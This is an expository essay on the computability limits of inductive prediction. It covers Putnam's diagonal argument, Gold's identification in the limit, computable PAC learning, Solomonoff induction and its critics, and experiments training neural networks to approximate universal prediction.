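A predictor's probabilities may be real numbers that a program can only approximate, and no program can always tell whether such a number is exactly 1/2 or very slightly more. But the program that builds the sequence only needs to estimate the probability of a 1 to within 0.1, and output a 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and a 1 otherwise. The predictor then gives the actual bit a probability of at most 0.6, so it loses at least about 0.74 bits at every step.

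### If the predictor is uncomputable

Uncomputable predictors have opposing sequences too, since any rule that turns records into probabilities has a less likely observation at every step (or a tie). Producing the sequence involves running the predictor, so the sequence is computable whenever the predictor is. An uncomputable predictor's opposing sequence may be uncomputable, in which case someone who knows that the world is computable can ignore it.

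Giving up computability doesn't produce a predictor that always succeeds. If a predictor can look up the halting lamp's state at any step, a program with the same access can produce the predictor's opposing sequence. Sterkenburg notes that the same is true of stronger sources of uncomputable answers. The next section covers Ray Solomonoff's attempt to escape the argument by combining predictors.

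Putnam's alternative to Carnap's project was a method that always predicts with the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits the record. If the true hypothesis is computable and somebody eventually proposes it, the method will settle on correct predictions. Putnam concluded that prediction needs theories and that no fixed rule could go straight from observations to predictions.

Putnam's alternative escapes the argument only if no program could make the proposals. If a program did, the program and the method together would be a computable predictor, and the program would never propose the sequence built to defeat that predictor. The alternative therefore depends on whether human inventiveness is computable, which is close to the question Penrose later raised about mathematicians.

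Carnap replied that he agreed about the need for theories, and that inductive logic would have to move to a richer language. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, found that a rich language creates a difficulty even without an opponent. Suppose we assign a probability to every sentence in a language that includes arithmetic, and all the truths of arithmetic must have probability 1. Anyone who could compute these probabilities could solve the halting problem, because "program 7 halts" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic. No formula of arithmetic can even define them. Mercier and colleagues then try a weaker framework based on what one can prove instead of what is true. The probabilities can then be defined, but they are still uncomputable.

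### Better predictors but no best one

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, considers predictors that simply name the next observation. Any computable predictor of this kind can be improved so that it also learns the sequence built to defeat the original. The new predictor combines the old one with a program for that sequence, and switches between them whenever the one in use makes an error.

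If the old predictor is eventually right about a sequence, then after the old predictor's last error, the new one can make at most one more error before it switches to the old predictor and stays with it. The same reasoning applies to the opposing sequence. The new predictor therefore succeeds wherever the old one did, and on at least one more sequence. It is also computable, so we can improve it in the same way. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

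### Finding the rule itself

A more ambitious method would find the rule behind the observations. In 1967, E. Mark Gold introduced a standard for this called *identification in the limit*. After each observation, the method outputs a program. It identifies the sequence if it eventually settles on one program that produces the whole sequence.

An uncomputable method can identify every computable sequence through *identification by enumeration*, as the ideal inquirer did in the previous section. Its list contains at least one program for each computable sequence and no program that ever fails to produce an observation, and it always outputs the first program that fits the record.

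No program can produce the list, for the diagonal reason we met with Dobrev's search. A computable method might conceivably manage without one, but Gold proved that none does. Suppose a computable method could identify every computable sequence. We could then build a sequence on which it never settles:

1. Start with any record and note which program the method names.
2. Consider two continuations, one with the lamp lit forever and one with it dark forever. Both are computable, so the method must eventually name a correct program for each. No program is correct for both, so the method must change its answer on at least one of them.
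3. Run the method on longer and longer parts of both continuations until it changes its answer, and add that part to the record.
4. Repeat with the longer record.

The search in step 3 always ends, so a program can follow these instructions and the resulting sequence is computable. But the method changes its answer infinitely often on this sequence, which contradicts the assumption that it identifies every computable sequence.

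### What computable methods can learn

A computable method can still work through a list of computable sequences if a program can produce the list. Belot reports a theorem of Jānis Bārzdiņš that some computable predictor is eventually always right on every sequence in a class exactly when some such list includes the whole class.

We can get such a list from a successful predictor by letting it continue every finite record, treating its own predictions as observations, as we did with the halting lamp. The list includes every sequence the predictor learns, because it predicts correctly after its last error, so continuing the record through that error reproduces the rest of the sequence.

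One way to get a useful list is to give every program a time limit of 2ⁿ steps to compute the *n*th observation, and use "dark" if it hasn't finished. Every program then gives an observation for every *n*, and the list includes all the sequences that programs can compute within the limit. Any other computable limit would work too, however large. Lenore and Manuel Blum summed up the theorem by saying that the predictable sequences are essentially those that a program can compute quickly.

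Identifying the rule behind a sequence can be easier than predicting its terms. The Blums call a sequence self-describing if it begins with *k* ones and a zero, and program number *k* produces it. A method can identify all such sequences by reading *k* and naming program *k*. But no computable predictor learns to predict them all. By a standard theorem, a program can use its own number. So for any computable predictor, we can write a program that outputs that many ones, then a zero, and then at each step a symbol other than the one predicted. Its output is self-describing, and the predictor is wrong at every step after the zero.

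One could try to predict by running program *k*. This works for self-describing sequences, but on other records program *k* may run forever, and the predictors in Bārzdiņš's theorem must always produce a prediction. Belot also reports Kārlis Podnieks's result that a single predictor, if it may sometimes run forever, can be right about every computable sequence at all but a vanishing share of steps.

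This predictor is of little practical use because an agent that waits for every answer may wait forever at some step and never act again. If the agent stops waiting after a set time, it is using an ordinary computable predictor, and a sequence can be built to defeat it.

### Guesses with finitely many errors

In *Comparison of Identification Criteria for Machine Inductive Inference* (1983), John Case and Carl Smith report a result by the logician Leo Harrington that a single computable method succeeds on every computable sequence under a weaker standard than Gold's. The method may change its guess forever, but from some point on, each guess must be wrong at only finitely many steps.

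Roughly, after *n* observations, the method names a program that calculates the observation at step *x* in two stages. The program first spends *x* steps of computing on each of the first *x* programs in a numbered list of all programs, to see which reproduce all *n* observations. It then runs the first one that succeeded to get a value for step *x*, or outputs "dark" if none did.

Suppose program 500 is the first that produces the world's sequence. Every earlier program gives a wrong value or no value at some step, so none of them can reproduce a long enough record. Once *x* is large enough, program 500 is among the programs tried and runs long enough to reproduce the record, so the guess for step *x* is right. The guess is therefore wrong at only finitely many steps.

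Those errors often include the next observation. Suppose program 500 needs *x*² computing steps to produce the observation at step *x*. It needs 338,350 computing steps to reproduce a record of 100 observations. The guess is sure to be right from step 338,350 onward, but may be wrong at step 101. After 1,000 observations, it is sure to be right only from step 333,833,500. The agent never reaches the steps at which its current guess is sure to be right.

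Allowing more computing time would fix this example, but any computable time limit is too short for some computable worlds. Harrington's method can therefore, at every stage, predict all but finitely many future observations correctly and still get the next one wrong.

### Learning from random examples

In these proofs, an opponent that can run the method chooses every observation. Machine learning theorists often study a less adversarial setting, where examples are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution. Each example is an input with a label, such as 0 or 1. In *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, the learner is given a class of functions and must, with high probability, output a function whose error rate is close to the lowest in the class.

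If learners need not be computable, a class of functions is PAC learnable exactly when its *VC dimension* is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. In 2020, Agarwal and co-authors asked what happens if the learner and the functions it outputs must be computable.

*On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) describes one of their examples. For each program *i*, the class contains a function that labels 2*i* as 1, and also labels 2*i* + 1 as 1 if program *i* halts on input *i*. It labels all other inputs 0. Each function is computable, and the class has VC dimension 1, but a computable learner that must choose from this class cannot succeed. If every example is 2*i* with label 1, the learner has to choose the function for program *i*, and that function's label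 for 2*i* + 1 shows whether program *i* halts on *i*.

This learner fails only because it has to choose a function from the class. It would succeed if it could output any function with at most two 1s. Sterkenburg proves that computable learners cannot learn a different class even when they can output functions from outside that class.

This class contains one function for each stage of guessing about the halting lamp. The function for stage *s* labels a program "lit" if it halts within *s* steps and "dark" otherwise. The class's VC dimension is also 1, because no function in it labels the slower of two programs "lit" and the faster one "dark".

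Suppose a computable learner could learn this class. A learner that has seen only half of a large set of inputs can't do well on every labelling of the whole set. A program can find a labelling on which the learner does badly by running the learner on possible samples. No stage can produce that labelling, because the learner does well on all the stages. So for some *n*, a program can take any *n* programs and find a pattern of "lit" and "dark" that no stage shows.

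We can write *n* programs that use one another's numbers to calculate this forbidden pattern. Each program halts if the pattern labels it "lit" and runs forever if the pattern labels it "dark". Once all the "lit" programs have halted, the current stage shows the forbidden pattern, which is a contradiction. Putnam's proof also defeats a computable method by running it and doing what it rules out.

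*Find a witness or shatter* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) shows that a class is computably learnable exactly when, for some *k*, a program can take any *k* + 1 inputs and find a labelling that no function in the class produces. A finite VC dimension guarantees that such labellings exist, but not that a program can find them. The paper also constructs a class that computable learners can learn by choosing functions from it, although no program can compute an upper limit on how many examples they need. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) likewise notes that the different notions of computable learning are no longer equivalent.

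*On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2025) extends this kind of condition from two labels to any finite number. It also explains why it matters whether some function in the class fits the data perfectly. If a program can list the class and the class has finite VC dimension, a learner can go down the list until it finds a perfect fit, but the search never ends if there isn't one.

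Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, study predicting one observation at a time. Their adversary can switch functions as it goes, as long as some function in the class fits all the labels so far. They prove that for some classes that a program can list, an uncomputable learner can make only finitely many errors on every sequence, but no computable learner can.

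The stages of the halting lamp show how this can happen. An adversary can give the lamp's true answers forever, because every finite set of them matches some stage. The adversary then follows an uncomputable function, even though every function in the class is computable. An uncomputable learner can cope by working through a list that contains every stage and the lamp itself, but a computable learner will make infinitely many errors, as the previous section showed.

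This can't happen if some learner, computable or not, never makes more than a fixed number of errors, such as 67, on any sequence the adversary can produce. If a program can also list those sequences, then some computable learner has a fixed limit on its errors too.

The classes built from halting programs are rather artificial. Sterkenburg gives the more ordinary example of intervals, where a function labels the numbers between two endpoints 1 and all others 0. Given any sample, a program can find an interval that makes the fewest errors on it, and this is enough to learn the class. The halting-program classes prove that computability is an extra requirement on a learner, but they give little reason to expect trouble in everyday learning problems.

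### How common is failure?

For predictors that name the next observation, Belot also asks how many sequences they fail to learn. After any finite record, only one continuation makes all the predictor's later predictions right. Any such predictor, computable or not, is therefore right from some point on for only countably many sequences, and fails on continuum many.

Counting is less informative if the predictor and the world are both computable, because the successes and failures are then both countably infinite. Belot compares them using a game in which two players take turns adding one or more observations to a sequence. One wants the predictor to succeed and the other wants it to fail.

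The player who wants the predictor to fail can always win, even if the predictor is allowed infinitely many errors as long as their share approaches zero. On each turn, this player doubles the length of the sequence, making each new observation the opposite of the prediction. If there are 50 observations so far, the player adds 50 more, and at least half of the 100 predictions are then wrong. The share of errors returns to at least half on every turn, so it can't approach zero.

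Because the player who wants failure can always win, the sequences on which the predictor succeeds form a *meagre* set. If the predictor is computable, so is the winning strategy, and the computable sequences the predictor learns are *effectively meagre* among all computable sequences. In this sense, every computable predictor fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on, even when only computable worlds are considered.

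However, a meagre set can have probability 1. If we flip a fair coin forever, the share of heads almost surely approaches one half. The sequences for which this happens form a meagre set, because a player could keep adding long runs of heads to prevent it. So Belot's result doesn't tell us how likely a predictor is to fail in the actual world, where the patterns it can learn may well be more likely.

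## Mixing all computable predictors

For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it predicts badly and some other computable predictor predicts well. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed combining all the computable predictors. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, averages their predictions, giving more weight to the predictors that have done well so far.

We number the predictors and give each a positive starting weight, choosing weights that add up to at most 1. The mixture's probability for an observation is the weighted average of the predictors' probabilities. After each observation, we multiply each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to what happened, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

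A mixture of just three predictors works the same way. Suppose the first has a starting weight of 1/2 and always gives even odds. The other two have starting weights of 1/4 each. One assigns probability 1 to the lamp always being lit, and the other assigns probability 1 to it alternating, starting with lit. Suppose also that the lamp actually alternates, starting with lit.

| Step | Lamp | Weight of "even odds" | Weight of "always lit" | Weight of "alternates" | Mixture's probability for what happened | Loss (bits) |
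|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lit | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 2 | dark | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | lit | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.26 |
| 4 | dark | 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 | 9/10 | 0.15 |

So far, the predictor that predicts alternation has lost 0 bits and the mixture has lost 1.83 bits. If the lamp keeps alternating, the mixture's total loss approaches 2 bits but never reaches it.

### Why the regret has a limit

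The 2 bits come from the predictor's starting weight, since −log₂(1/4) = 2. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the same holds for any predictor in any such mixture.

Let *P*ᵢ(*x*) be the probability that predictor *i* gives to a whole history *x*, which we get by multiplying its probabilities at each step. Averaging and updating as above gives the history the probability

*M*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(*x*),

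where *w*ᵢ is predictor *i*'s starting weight. For the table, this is 1/2 × 1/16 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = 9/32, which is also the product of the mixture's four probabilities. No term in the sum is negative, so *M*(*x*) is at least *w*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(*x*) for every *i*. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides, we find that the mixture's total loss is at most predictor *i*'s total loss plus −log₂ *w*ᵢ. The regret relative to predictor *i* therefore never exceeds −log₂ *w*ᵢ. The proof makes no assumption about where the history came from, so it holds on every sequence.

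In Solomonoff's version, the weights depend on program length. A predictor whose shortest program is 100 bits long gets a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the chance of producing that program by flipping a coin 100 times. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, by the Kraft–McMillan inequality. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) accordingly states the limit on regret as a program length.

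A rival with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ can thus gain at most 100 bits on the mixture, even over an infinite future. Suppose this rival predicts the lamp perfectly. The mixture loses at least one bit whenever it gives the truth a probability of 1/2 or less, so it can do this at most 100 times. It can give the truth 90% or less at most 657 times, and 99% or less at most 6,896 times. We don't know when those steps will come. The mixture might predict well for a billion steps and then lose many bits at once because the lamp's rule changes.

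The proof works with any weights above zero. Since the weights add up to at most 1, no more than 2¹⁰⁰ predictors can have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or more. Some predictors must therefore get more weight than others, but they need not be the ones with short programs. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Sterkenburg argued that the method therefore doesn't justify Occam's razor, and that its characteristic assumption is computability.

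Program length also depends on the programming language. A predictor that takes 100 bits in one language may take a million in another. For any two languages, this difference has a limit that holds for all predictors, because a fixed program can translate between them. But the translator can be arbitrarily long, depending on the languages. Young notes that a bad enough choice of language can make the limits on regret arbitrarily large.

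### A computable world or computable rivals

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* treats the items in the mixture as possible worlds and presents the method as an ideal for predicting sequences that a computable process generated. If the world follows a computable measure, the mixture's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) also gives a limit on the total error, where the error at each step is the squared difference between the mixture's probability and the true one, summed over the possible observations. The expected total over infinitely many steps is at most 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the measure, or about 69 for a 100-bit program. These guarantees require the world to be computable, which no finite record can establish.

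We can also think of the items in the mixture as methods of prediction. The limit on regret then compares the mixture with every method that a person or machine could carry out by following a rule, and it applies even if the world is uncomputable. We only have to assume that the rival methods are computable, and the original Church-Turing thesis is enough to justify that assumption. Sterkenburg compares this with an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach accepted that nobody could prove that induction would succeed, but tried to show that it would succeed if any method could.

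For example, the lamp that gives the halting answers only at powers of 2 is uncomputable, but we found a computable predictor that loses only 20 bits on it in the first million steps. If that predictor's program is 60 bits long, the mixture loses at most 80 bits over those steps. On the original halting lamp, the mixture also loses at most a fixed number of bits more than any given computable predictor. It may still predict that lamp badly, and somebody who could look up the halting answers would have an advantage over it that grows without limit.

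### The orb and Chaitin's constant

An online debate about the method used an imaginary dialogue to test this second interpretation, in which the mixture competes with other methods. Alice predicts with the mixture. Bob, an ordinary human, has found an orb in the solar system that he believes is emitting the digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a program chosen by coin flips will halt. He has worked out the first two digits, and they match the orb's output. Alice is only mildly surprised, because two decimal digits match by chance one time in 100, which amounts to 6.6 bits.

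Bob then says he can predict the rest of the digits and Alice can't. But the digits are algorithmically random, so no program can do better than guessing in the long run, and Bob has no other way to calculate them. Alice gives the possible digits roughly equal probabilities and does about as well as Bob.

Bob adds that the orb helps predict other things. The first *n* binary digits of Chaitin's constant determine which programs of up to *n* bits halt. Bob can find out which by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length) to a running total whenever one halts. Once the total reaches the number formed by those *n* digits, any program of at most *n* bits that is still running will run forever, because halting would push the total above the constant. Some programs halt only if they find a proof of a particular conjecture, so Bob can tell which conjectures have proofs before mathematicians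 find them.

Alice has noticed this too. Her mixture includes programs that treat the orb's next digit as noise but use the digits already shown to predict everything else. If Bob's method is a 1,000-bit program, he can gain at most 1,000 bits on her.

Strictly speaking, Bob's method is not a computable predictor, because it doesn't always give an answer. If the orb's number were too large, the running total would never reach it and Bob would wait forever. An extended mixture, described below, includes methods like this.

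One critic thought Alice would dismiss the orb's past successes as coincidence, since all her programs regard its digits as noise. But a program can give even odds to the orb's next digit and still rely on its earlier ones. And because her regret is limited, Alice can't forever treat a pattern as coincidence if one of her programs exploits it. The critic then doubted that a single orb would help much with physical predictions, because nothing physical runs a program forever. A simpler example uses two orbs that emit the same digits, one slightly later than the other. Alice soon learns to predict the second orb by copying the first.

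Another critic worried that if every program had to reproduce a camera's images exactly, Alice might favour needlessly complicated programs that encode every random speck. The reply was that a program has to encode the specks whichever theory of the scene it uses, so they don't favour a bad theory. Suppose one theory takes 100 bits more to write down but makes errors 5% smaller, which saves log₂ 1.05, or about 0.07 bits, per observation. After about 1,420 observations it has saved enough bits to offset its extra length, and after about 95 more it has 100 times the weight of the other theory. Noise is even less of a problem for predictors that give probabilities, because they don't have to encode the specks.

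A person can also think "the world is uncomputable", and it's hard to see which of Alice's programs expresses that thought. This makes no difference to prediction if Bob uses the thought to change his probabilities by some rule, because one of Alice's programs follows the same rule. But it matters if we want an explanation, because Alice has good predictions and a huge collection of weighted programs, but nothing in the collection is a statement that the orb emits Chaitin's constant.

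The objection that Bob himself might be uncomputable is harder to answer, since a world that contains such an orb might also contain uncomputable brains. A defender of the method can treat Bob's intuitions as another orb. Alice can then learn to copy Bob if he announces each prediction before the event, but if he keeps his predictions to himself, she can't, and his lead may grow forever. So even if we assume only that rival methods are computable, we are still assuming something about the world, because the rivals are part of it.

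### Letting in programs that may never answer

No real person could be Alice, because the mixture is not computable. Leike and Hutter prove this in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) by combining Putnam's argument with the limit on regret. If the mixture were computable, its opposing sequence would be computable too, and the mixture would lose at least one bit at every step of that sequence. But the mixture would also include a predictor that is certain of the sequence. If that predictor has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, the mixture can lose at most 5,000 bits in total, which contradicts its losing at least 5,001 bits by step 5,001.

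Mixing all computable predictors is hard in practice because no program can list them all without also listing programs that sometimes never produce an output. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, made the method rigorous around 1970 by including those programs in the mixture.

Levin's construction uses machines that take an endless series of coin flips as input and print observations one at a time, without ever erasing any. Each machine assigns a history the probability that the machine's output begins with that history. Suppose a machine prints "lit" forever if the first two flips are both heads, prints "dark" forever if they are heads and then tails, and prints nothing if the first flip is tails. It assigns "lit" and "dark" a probability of 1/4 each, and the remaining 1/2 goes to no observation at all. A *semi-measure* is an assignment of probabilities that allows such gaps, so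 the probabilities of the ways a history can continue may add up to less than the probability of the history itself.

A program can approach these probabilities from below. It tries all the series of flips in parallel and adds 2⁻ᵏ to a running total whenever a new series of *k* flips makes the machine print the history. The total never falls and never exceeds the true probability, but the program can't compute how far the total still has to rise. Functions that a program can approach from below like this are called *semi-computable*.

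A program can list all the machines of this kind, because it doesn't have to check whether they will keep printing. Mixing their semi-measures with computable weights gives another semi-computable semi-measure. Levin's mixture is therefore one of the items it mixes, which is impossible for a mixture of computable predictors. The proof of the limit on regret works as before. We can also get such a mixture by giving coin flips to a universal machine, which uses the first flips to choose a machine to imitate and the rest as that machine's input.

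### Predictions that settle only in the limit

Levin's mixture gives a probability to each history. To predict that the lamp will be lit next, we have to divide the probability of the history followed by "lit" by the probability of the history so far. Suppose that our estimates rise like this as the program runs:

| Stage | History so far | History followed by "lit" | Prediction of "lit" |
|---|---|---|---|
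| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 57% |

Both estimates can only rise, but their ratio can rise or fall. The ratio converges to the correct prediction, so the predictions are limit-computable. This means that a program's guesses eventually come as close as we like to the correct probability, although we can't tell when they have.

Leike and Hutter prove that the predictions are not semi-computable either. Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. Suppose a program could approach every prediction from below. We could then build a sequence as follows:

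1. Consider keeping the lamp lit from now on, and search for a step at which the predictor gives "lit" a probability above 1/2.
2. Keep the lamp lit until that step, then make it dark once.
3. Repeat with the longer record.

The search in step 1 always succeeds. If the lamp stays lit from some point on, its behaviour is computable, so the predictor eventually gives "lit" a probability above 1/2, and estimating that probability from below eventually confirms this. The whole sequence is therefore computable, and the predictor should learn to predict it. But each time the lamp goes dark, which happens infinitely often, the predictor has given "dark" a probability below 1/2.

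Leike and Hutter compare a limit-computable prediction to an *anytime algorithm*, which a user can stop whenever they like to get a provisional answer.

Filling the gaps in the probabilities doesn't help. Solomonoff rescaled the predictions so that "lit" and "dark" add up to 1, but then even the probabilities of histories are only limit-computable. If we instead remove all the programs that print only finitely many observations, Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines the result is not even limit-computable. We would have to know which programs print forever, which is as hard as knowing which programs halt on every input.

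### What a cut-off loses

A predictor has to answer before the next observation, so we have to stop improving the estimate at some point. Sterkenburg points out that a program either can or can't decide when to stop. If it can, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so it has an opposing sequence. It loses at least 0.7 bits at every step of that sequence, so after a million steps its regret relative to a predictor that expected the sequence is at least 700,000 bits, and no starting weight limits this regret. If a program can't decide when to stop, then whoever does decide is doing something uncomputable, and we still have no computable way to get the predictions, even though we can approximate them.

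A cut-off still leaves a weaker guarantee. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, considers mixtures of smaller classes of programs. If a program can list a class whose members always answer, and can compute their weights, their mixture is computable. One such class contains every predictor that answers within 2ⁿ computing steps at step *n*. The mixture's regret relative to each member has the same upper limit as before. The guarantee doesn't apply to predictors outside the class, and there are always some, including the one that is certain of the mixture's opposing sequence.

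### A gold standard?

Defenders of Solomonoff's method don't expect anyone to run it. Sterkenburg quotes Solomonoff's 1997 suggestion that it can be "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Ideals of rationality are often beyond what any person can achieve, but we can still try to get closer to them. Versions of the method that limit program length and computing time approach the original as those limits are raised.

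Young defends the method by arguing that a solution that assumes unlimited computing power can help us understand a problem. Young also thinks the usual version leaves out training on a set of examples. If we join the examples into one long sequence, their order may contain information unrelated to the source, for instance because somebody sorted them. Young therefore mixes over all universal machines and updates their weights on each example in turn. This gives the same class of predictors as Solomonoff's. The total excess error on the examples has an upper bound that depends on the complexity of their source, so the average excess error per example approaches zero.

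The method may not be ideal even for a reasoner with unlimited power. A lamp that one can only watch has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories of 1,000 steps. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one history has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less. "The first such history in alphabetical order" is a short description, yet the mixture gives that history almost no probability. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* mentions "unformalizability problems" and raises the question of whether the method represents ideal reasoning or just works well enough. This short description doesn't help a computable rival, because no program can work out in general which history the description refers to. The example counts more against the claim that the method gives high probability to everything simple than against the claim that it is ideal.

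The philosopher Sven Neth presented a dilemma for the gold-standard view in 2023. Solomonoff's method has a different version for each universal machine. Ten lit steps may be strong evidence for an eleventh in one version, but evidence that the lamp is about to go dark in another. Defenders reply that all the versions almost surely converge as the record grows. When critics object that no version is computable, defenders reply that we can use a computable approximation. Neth argues that they can't give both replies, because two computable approximations need not converge.

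We can see this by taking any computable approximation *P* and building its opposing sequence. Let *Q* be an equal mixture of *P* and a predictor that gives that sequence probability 1. *Q* is also computable, and it adds only one program to *P*. If the lamp follows the sequence, the probability *Q* gives each new observation approaches 1, while the probability *P* gives it never exceeds 1/2, so their predictions never converge.

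Defenders could accept only approximations that agree about which sequences are impossible. But any computable predictor gives zero probability to some computable sequence, so they would be assuming more about the world than that it is computable. They could also say that their real probabilities are the uncomputable ones and that the approximation is a tool for estimating them. But if everything a person or machine did followed a computable approximation, it is unclear what would make one set of uncomputable probabilities theirs rather than another.

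The dilemma doesn't affect the weaker guarantee for a listed class. Two mixtures over the same class each have bounded regret relative to every member, even if the mixtures disagree with each other. But choosing the class means deciding which patterns to prepare for, a decision Solomonoff's method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Sterkenburg concluded in 2026 that Solomonoff's method gives very little guidance as a gold standard. Any computable method counts as an approximation to it for some choice of universal machine and cut-off, since we can design a machine that runs only that method within the cut-off. So describing machine learning as approaching Solomonoff's method is uninformative. As advice, it amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, which doesn't help us decide which approximations will work better in practice. Sterkenburg would rather researchers studied the assumptions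 built into each learning method and where those assumptions are appropriate.

This is persuasive as long as the universal machine is unspecified. Once we fix the machine, we can measure how far a particular predictor is from the mixture and study what being close to it implies. Researchers have started to do both with neural networks.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the first experiment of this kind in 2024. They generated random programs in a small language with seven instructions, ran each for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They then trained neural networks to predict the next symbol. A network with the lowest possible average log loss would give the same predictions as a mixture of all the programs, each weighted by how often the generator produces it.

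The experiment compared five kinds of network in three sizes. Each network trained for 500,000 rounds on 128 sequences at a time, or 64 million sequences. Larger networks had lower regret, and regret rose with the length of the program behind a sequence. The true mixture was not available, so the researchers compared the networks with a rather loose upper limit on its loss. All the networks had lower loss than this limit. In a separate test, the researchers trained networks on a simpler family of random sources for which a program can compute the ideal mixture. The largest Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) predicted these sources as well as the ideal mixture.

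The Transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. Young and Witbrock, in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), suggested that this might be due to how the networks represented a symbol's position, since training had included no positions beyond 256. Grau-Moya and colleagues said they could not guarantee that any of their networks had the universality of Solomonoff's method.

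Bloem replaced the random programs with random neural networks. Each one turned random characters into a partly predictable sequence of 512 characters, and later networks often received the output of earlier ones as input. A Transformer trained on these sequences then predicted six datasets it had never seen, without further training. On all six, it lost less than 8 bits per character, the loss from giving all 256 possible characters equal probability, and larger versions did better still. On some datasets it also beat a simple statistical model that predicts each character from up to five preceding ones. Training first on the generated sequences also made further training on real data, including natural language and code, faster and improved results on new data.

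Grau-Moya and colleagues suggested that large language models might roughly approximate Solomonoff's method, because they can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in their input. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects this idea. Sterkenburg's point applies to both sides, because whether a model approximates Solomonoff's method has no definite answer until someone specifies a universal machine and a measure of closeness.

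*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) does specify both and works out the consequences. If a network's expected total log loss is at most η bits above the mixture's when a world is drawn at random according to the starting weights, then its total squared error, averaged over worlds drawn this way, is at most 0.69η more than the mixture's. For a single world of weight *w*, however, the excess can be of the order of η/*w*, which is about 10²⁷ if η is a thousandth of a bit and *w* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

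The difference comes from records to which the mixture assigns low probability. Suppose the mixture gives one record a probability of one in a million. A network might match the mixture's predictions except after this record, when it gives even odds for the next 1,000 steps. On average, this adds at most a thousandth of a bit to the network's total loss, because the record hardly ever occurs. But in a world that always produces the record, the network guesses for 1,000 steps, even if the mixture already predicts the pattern well.

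Li and Teng show that extra training on an important but rare family of worlds reduces this risk. If the family makes up a tenth of the training data, the excess error averaged over the family is at most on the order of 10η, plus a constant, no matter how rare the family was originally.

The average guarantee also depends on the choice of universal machine. If program lengths on two machines differ by up to *c* bits, a network trained with one machine's weights and tested with the other's may have up to 4ᶜ times the approximation error, or about 10¹² times for *c* = 20. We also have no reason to think that coin flips chose the actual world's program on either machine.

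## An opponent who tosses a coin

Dobrev's first reason for going beyond computable functions was chance. His example is a chess opponent, a program that looks three moves ahead, finds its two best moves and tosses a coin to choose between them. He could have made the program always play its best move, but he thought a deterministic world would be too simple.

Suppose an agent plays endless games against this opponent and has worked out how it finds its two moves, so only the coin tosses remain unknown. A deterministic model must predict a single move each time, so it has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right about the first 20 tosses. As we saw earlier, an endless series of fair tosses is almost surely uncomputable, so every computable deterministic model will almost surely predict a wrong move eventually.

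A model that gives each of the two moves a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit per move. A predictor with no information about chess might give all 4,096 pairs of squares equal probability, and would lose 12 bits per move. Over 40 moves, the model loses 40 bits and the predictor loses 480. The 40 bits are due to the coin's randomness, so no method, computable or not, has a lower expected loss.

### Models that may toss coins

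Dobrev fixes this by letting the agent's model, *g*′, call an *oracle*, an outside source of answers. His oracle returns a random value, like a die, whereas logicians usually study oracles with fixed answers, such as the halting lamp. The model is then no longer a computable function, because the same state and action can lead to different outcomes. But each model is still a finite program, so there are only countably many, and the agent can still plan with them. In his thesis, he has the agent average over the possible outcomes. If a move gains 10 points after one reply and loses 2 after the other, it is worth 4.

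He points out that language models work this way too. A function calculates the probability of each possible continuation, and one is then chosen at random according to those probabilities.

We can compute the probabilities of the tosses even though the tosses themselves are uncomputable. Suppose a program uses a fair coin to simulate a die. It tosses the coin three times and assigns six of the eight possible outcomes to the faces of the die. After either of the other two, it starts again. We can calculate the probability of a six by following every possible series of tosses. After one round, the program has produced a six with probability 1/8 and is still undecided with probability 1/4, so this probability lies between 1/8 and 3/8. After three rounds it lies between 0.164 and 0.180, and by continuing we can get as close to 1/6 as we like.

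The same calculation works for any program that tosses fair coins and gives an answer with probability 1, so its outputs follow a computable measure. Conversely, a program with a coin can produce observations from any computable measure. To light the lamp with probability *p*, it generates a random number between 0 and 1 by tossing the coin for each binary digit, and lights the lamp if the number is below *p*. *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (2012) sets out this equivalence for programs that output finite texts, and we can apply it to one observation at a time. Dobrev's repair therefore amounts to replacing computable functions with computable measures.

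A fair coin doesn't give a model access to uncomputable facts. Ord and Kieu (2004), in *Using biased coins as oracles*, consider a machine that tosses a fair coin and answers each question correctly with probability above 1/2. An ordinary program can compute the same answers without the coin by following all the possible tosses, adding up the probability of each answer, and stopping when one of them passes 1/2.

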